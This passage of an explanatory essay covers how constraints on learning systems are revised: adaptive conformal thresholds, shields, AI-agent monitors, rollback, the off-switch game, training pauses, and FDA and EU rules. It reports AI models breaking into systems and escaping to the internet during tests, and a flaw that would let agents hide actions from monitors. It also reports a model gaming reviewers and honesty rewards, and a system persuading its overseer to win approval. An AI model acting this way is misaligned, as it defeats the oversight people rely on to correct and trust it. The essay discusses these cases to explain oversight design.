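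Other learners may then train on the changed environment. Suppose the traffic app freezes its forecast for the river road at 800 cars, and 600 come. The council's planning model trains on the lower count and classifies the road as quiet, so the council turns one lane into a cycle path. 600 cars are then enough to jam the road, so drivers start to avoid it and the frozen forecast becomes even less accurate.

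In Vaid and colleagues' simulations, a kidney-injury model altered the records that a later mortality model learned from. Freezing the kidney model afterward would not have restored those records. A frozen chatbot likewise keeps adding text to the web, where other companies can collect it to train their own models.

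## Constraints that are revised while the system runs

Even if a model is frozen, the world around it changes, so a limit that suited it at launch may not suit it a year later. The people in charge can revise the limit while the system runs, but something has to stay fixed as they do. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a revision had corrected the limit or merely loosened it.

### A threshold that learns

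Suppose the traffic app publishes a range for the river road, such as 600 to 740 cars, and the company wants the actual count to fall outside it 10% of the time. *Conformal inference* is a standard way to choose the range's width. The company collects the errors of past forecasts and makes the range just wide enough to have included 90% of past counts. This works with any forecasting model, but it assumes that past and future data are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Drivers break that assumption when they respond to each new forecast.

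Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the width correct itself. Let α be the target miss rate, here 0.1, and let αₜ be the rate that the company uses to set the range in round t. If the count falls outside the range, errₜ is 1; otherwise it is 0. After each round,

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

where γ is the step size. With a step of 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ from 0.1 to 0.091, so the next range has to include 90.9% of past errors instead of 90%. A hit raises αₜ by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss.

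Over T rounds, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

If αₜ starts at 0.1 and the step is 0.01, this comes to 0.0091 after 10,000 rounds, so the miss rate must lie between about 9.1% and 10.9%. An app that publishes a range every hour would reach 10,000 rounds in about 14 months.

The proof relies on αₜ staying between −γ and 1 + γ. If αₜ falls below zero, the range includes every possible count, so the next round can't be a miss and αₜ doesn't fall any further. If αₜ rises above 1, the range is empty, so the next round must be a miss and αₜ comes down. The net change in αₜ over T rounds is γ times the gap between the number of misses the target allows and the number that occurred. Since αₜ stays within a fixed interval, the gap is bounded too, and dividing it by T gives the bound.

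This argument doesn't depend on where the data come from, so the bound holds even if drivers respond strongly, unlike the convergence theorem for retraining. But the company has to find out after every round whether the outcome fell outside the range, which a bank can't do for applicants it turns away.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices, with a 90% target and a step of 0.005. They examined 12 shares and plotted four on which a fixed threshold clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive threshold's hit rate over two-year windows stayed within the variation that chance alone would produce. But the method did not cause the changes in the market, because no trader was responding to its ranges.

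The step size matters more over short periods. With a step of 0.01, the bound for a range published nightly is 0.25 after a year, which guarantees almost nothing. A step of 0.1 reduces the bound to 0.027, but a single miss then moves αₜ from 0.1 to 0.01, and the ranges swing between narrow and very wide.

### What an average permits

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one because it covers only the average over the stream of data. Over 10,000 rounds, it permits about 1,000 misses and counts them all equally, so a miss that kills somebody raises the miss rate by a hundredth of a percentage point. The rule widens the next range only after the death has occurred.

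This kind of limit also lets misses cluster, and it is loosest after a long run of hits. After 900 hits in a row, αₜ has risen from 0.1 to 1 and the range has shrunk to almost nothing. If conditions then change, the app can miss 112 times in a row before αₜ falls below zero and the range includes everything again.

The council could use a similar rule to keep School Lane under its cap of 200 cars for 90% of hours. The app would show the route to fewer drivers after each breach and to slightly more after each hour under the cap. The proof applies only if some setting makes a breach impossible, just as a forecast range that includes every possible count makes a miss impossible. At launch, the app can prevent a breach by showing the route to nobody. Once 250 drivers an hour know the short cut, they can breach the cap without the app, and the rule keeps reducing the number of drivers shown the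 route without enough effect. A threshold adjusted this way therefore needs a fixed target, a fixed definition of a miss and a setting that always prevents one.

### Shields and the models behind them

If a constraint must never be breached, each action has to be checked before it is taken. A *runtime monitor* is a separate component that checks a running system and can block, replace or stop its actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a *shield*, a runtime monitor that comes with a proof.

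Engineers compute a shield from a safety rule and an *abstraction*, a simplified model of everything the environment might do. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water leaves it at up to 1 litre a second and enters at 1 to 2 litres a second while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The tank must never run dry or overflow, which in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, is

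$$\mathbf{G}(\text{level}>0)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}(\text{level}<100)$$

where **G** means "at every moment".

A program then treats the tank's operation as a game. In each turn, the environment makes any move that the abstraction allows and the controller opens or closes the valve. The controller loses if it ever breaks a rule. The program works out the states from which the controller can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. The shield permits every action that is certain to keep the tank within those states and forbids the rest. For example, it forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres at 2 litres a second.

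A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the learner choose and replace an unsafe choice. With replacement, designers may penalise the learner for the unsafe choice or give it whatever reward the replacement earns. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases, because the learner may still choose unsafe actions. If a tank has never overflowed with the shield on, that doesn't show that the shield can be safely removed.

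The proof doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it still holds after any number of updates. It also covers every environmental response that fits the abstraction, whether or not the learner caused it. The control barrier functions that engineers use for aircraft give a similar guarantee, and both guarantees can fail when the environment no longer fits the abstraction. Suppose a plumber fits a new pipe that delivers 4 litres a second. If the valve opens when the tank holds 93 litres, the tank receives 12 more over the next three seconds and overflows, although the shield approved every step. This still counts mathematically as a win for the controller, because designers only require it to work in environments that fit the abstraction.

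The mismatch is detectable after one second, when the tank has gained 4 litres and the model allows at most 2, so an alarm that compares readings with the model could go off at 97 litres. Someone could still save the tank by closing the valve early, if the rule about wear can be overridden in an emergency. Designers should settle such priorities beforehand, because the alarm would leave less than a second to decide.

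*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates shield construction for small grid worlds and computes each shield once, before training. In one of these worlds, an adversary chases the agent, and the shield is computed assuming the adversary will make the worst moves for the agent. That assumption is sensible in a simulation whose possible moves never change. For a town, engineers would have to list what drivers might do, and nobody anticipated the car park short cut.

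A shield could revise its own model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work on adaptive shields and on shields for unknown dynamics. A shield that revises its model has to learn from data it has already restricted. If it never lets the valve open above 93 litres, it gets no evidence about what would happen if it did. It may therefore never correct a limit that is too strict, although experience can reveal one that is too permissive.

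### Monitors for AI agents

Nobody has an abstraction that covers everything an AI agent might do on the internet, so developers use monitors that recognise suspicious behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company built a classifier after its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. When the classifier detects an attempt to escape a test, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

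OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor with several stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

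These monitors don't need a model of the world, but they provide no proof either. An agent may act in ways they don't detect or in places they don't cover. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

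Developers therefore have to keep revising their monitors and exclude the monitors' output from the reward. If training penalises a model whenever a monitor raises an alarm, the model can increase its reward either by behaving well or by avoiding detection. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses during training for this reason.

### Tests, fallbacks and rollback

A company can also test each update before release. The test needs to include some cases that the current model didn't influence. Otherwise a series of harmful updates may pass, as they did at the shop, where each cut in promotion looked profitable on the latest data.

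Even a good test lets some bad updates through. Suppose 1% of updates are harmful and the test catches 95% of those. A company that releases 12 updates a day will then release a harmful one about every 167 days, so it needs a way to undo updates after release.

*Rollback* restores an earlier version of a system. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a version saved before the model learned these habits. It also changed the training tasks, because the same tasks would probably have taught the habits again.

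Rolling back a deployed model restores its old weights but leaves the world as it is. For example, the traffic app with a factor of 0.5 settles at a forecast of 667 cars. A new housing estate then raises the number of cars that would come if the app forecast zero from 1,000 to 1,300, and retraining moves the forecast to 867. If the company later restores the old version because of an unrelated fault, the app will forecast 667 cars and 967 will come in response, an error of 300 from a version that was accurate before the estate was built.

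Some systems need a *fallback policy*, a simple behaviour that engineers have already checked and that takes over when a monitor intervenes. For an agent in a security test, ending the task is enough. But an aircraft needs a working autopilot, and a hospital that switches off a faulty alert needs ordinary care to fall back on. A fallback can deteriorate while nobody uses it. If nurses stopped doing routine checks because the alerts made them seem unnecessary, switching off the alerts would leave patients with less care than they had before the hospital had alerts. The fallback therefore needs regular tests too.

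### Systems that ask first

People can correct a system directly if it doesn't resist. One proposal is to make the system uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them intervene. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this in 2016 as the *off-switch game*. The system can carry out a plan, drop it, or propose it to a person, who may stop it. It aims to benefit that person, who can judge what is beneficial better than the system can.

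Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the person if it is good and −20 if it is bad. The table gives the expected benefit of each choice for two levels of confidence that the plan is good.

| | Act without asking | Drop the plan | Ask someone who is always right | Ask someone who is wrong 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% confident | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% confident | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

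When the system is 60% confident that its plan is good, it does best by asking the person, even if the person sometimes makes mistakes. It has no reason to disable the off switch, because the person will mostly use it when the plan is bad. At 95% confidence, it should still ask a person who is always right, but it does better by acting alone if the person is wrong a fifth of the time.

A system that defers to people because it is uncertain will defer less as it learns, since data reduce uncertainty. We might accept that if its confidence were always justified. But because nobody gave transplant patients ECMO, the intensive-care model became certain that they would die. A system in that position would stop deferring just when it most needed correction. A stop command should therefore work regardless of what the system estimates about its own plan.

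The system may also influence the person who corrects it. Suppose it can describe any plan so persuasively that the person approves 95% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. If its objective is the person's benefit and it is 60% confident that a plan is good, persuasion lowers the expected result from 6 to −1.9, so it has a reason to keep the person well informed. If it instead scores a point for each approval, persuasion raises its chance of scoring from 60% to 95%. Chatbots that train on ratings have this kind of objective. Even the objective of benefiting the person breaks down if the system can change what the person wants, as the recommender did with Bob, because "benefit" then depends on which of his wants count.

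Uncertainty alone doesn't stop the system from influencing its own correction. The company could choose reviewers who don't talk to the system, give them records the system can't edit, and collect data on outcomes without relying on the system's account of events. Each step removes one source of that influence, but the reviewers still live in a world the system has changed.

### Correcting faster than the harm spreads

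Wiener feared that people would understand a machine's mistake only after it mattered. Preventing this requires detecting a fault, deciding what to do and doing it before the harm becomes irreversible. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. A car travelling at 20 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres a second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. If the driver takes one second to react, it needs 60. A rule to brake 50 metres from the edge would therefore fail with that driver, although it would work with one who reacted instantly.

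OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring surfacing suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI, staff are responsible for it. Pausing by default is sensible because the activity then stops when staff are unsure. Still, an agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in those 60 minutes. A classifier that blocks actions before they run avoids this delay, but it has to detect the danger immediately.

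The number of alerts matters as well as the delay. Anthropic trains its models on practice tasks with automatic scorers, and by spring 2026 it was producing these tasks faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge every task that the automated review flagged. If 120 flags arrive each week and reviewers can handle 100, the backlog grows by 20 a week, and after ten weeks a new flag waits two weeks for review. Tired or hurried reviewers may clear the queue by dismissing flags. Anthropic found that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, although it doesn't attribute this to their workload.

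In April 2026, it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged over 10% of the tasks in use. It reinstated each flagged task only after someone had fixed it. Slowing the learner gave the people making corrections time to catch up. Hiring more of them might not have worked as quickly.

Both companies stopped parts of the loop again that summer. After agents in a security test broke into another company's systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it hardened its research systems and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks and reported on 31 August that most training had resumed. In September, an OpenAI research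 model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after agents acting as attackers had found new ways to escape and engineers had closed off those routes, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay.

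These accounts are better evidence that companies can stop the loop than that the repairs worked. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes to the flaws they found. The companies also decided for themselves when to resume, under commercial pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that both were preparing to sell shares to the public. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

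A company can also revise its rule for when to stop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the revised policy commits the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, but it describes the public list of safety goals as "no hard commitments". A company can as easily abandon such goals because they are expensive as update them because they are wrong. Outsiders can tell which has happened only if the company has to publish its reasons and somebody else can check them.

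### Plans for change in medical devices

The law can give that power of approval to somebody outside the company. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a *predetermined change control plan*. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance. As Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should contain:

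- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, validate and implement them
- an assessment of their impact.

If the FDA authorises the plan as part of the original application, the manufacturer can make those changes without filing a new application, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* confirms that this applies to all three main routes to market: clearance for devices similar to existing ones, the "de novo" route for new types of device, and premarket approval. A significant change that the plan doesn't cover generally needs its own submission.

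So a hospital supplier could retrain its model every quarter under a plan that specifies the data, the tests and the pass mark. Although the model changes, the plan is a fixed constraint on the update rule, and it can fail as other fixed constraints do. For example, a plan that let the cancer centre retrain its model whenever the AUC hadn't fallen would not have detected the extra deaths. A better plan would require outcome data from some patients whose doctors didn't use the model, and would state in advance which results should stop the retraining.

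A regulator can require a medical algorithm to be *locked*, so that it always gives the same output for the same input, or let it keep learning after approval. Boris Babic and three colleagues argued in *Science* in 2019 that locking offers less protection than it seems to, because patients and medical practice change around a locked algorithm. They concluded that regulators should focus more on continuously monitoring risk than on planning for future changes to the algorithm.

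The hospital examples support their premise and show that the algorithm itself may cause the change in practice. They also show that monitoring only accuracy can mislead. Locking still has one advantage, which is that investigators can rule out a change in the algorithm when outcomes get worse. A plan for changes preserves some of this advantage if the manufacturer records every version and the dates each hospital used it.

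### The European Union's rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. The Act leaves the method to the provider. Somebody still has to judge what is possible and which outputs are biased, and the rule may miss a harmful loop, such as the shop's, that involves no bias in the usual sense.

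Amendments in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text, which also allows the European Commission to limit some requirements, including those in Article 15, for certain products where the product's own law gives at least equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits.

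A high-risk system needs a *conformity assessment*, a demonstration that it meets the Act's requirements, and a new one after any *substantial modification*. A change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. This is close to the American plan. For example, a bank could describe how it will retrain its credit model, then do so without a new assessment.

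However, the definition covers only changes to the AI system, not to the world around it. Suppose a bank never updates its credit model, but applicants learn to change the features it scores. The model's errors grow, even though the bank has modified nothing. The same would be true of the frozen traffic forecast if the Act covered it.

To address this, the Act requires *post-market monitoring*, in which providers collect and review experience from the use of their systems to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The Act's preamble, reproduced by AI Act Explorer, gives the risks from systems that continue to "learn" after sale as a reason for this duty. Article 72 also requires monitoring to examine interactions with other AI systems where relevant. This could have caught the problem in Vaid's simulations, where one hospital model altered the records that another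 learned from.

Providers must also report serious incidents, including deaths that a system directly or indirectly led to. This works when somebody can connect a death to the system. At the cancer centre, no single death looked unusual, and nobody could have said which patients would have lived with radiotherapy. The extra deaths would have shown up only in the overall death rate, so there might have been no incident to report.
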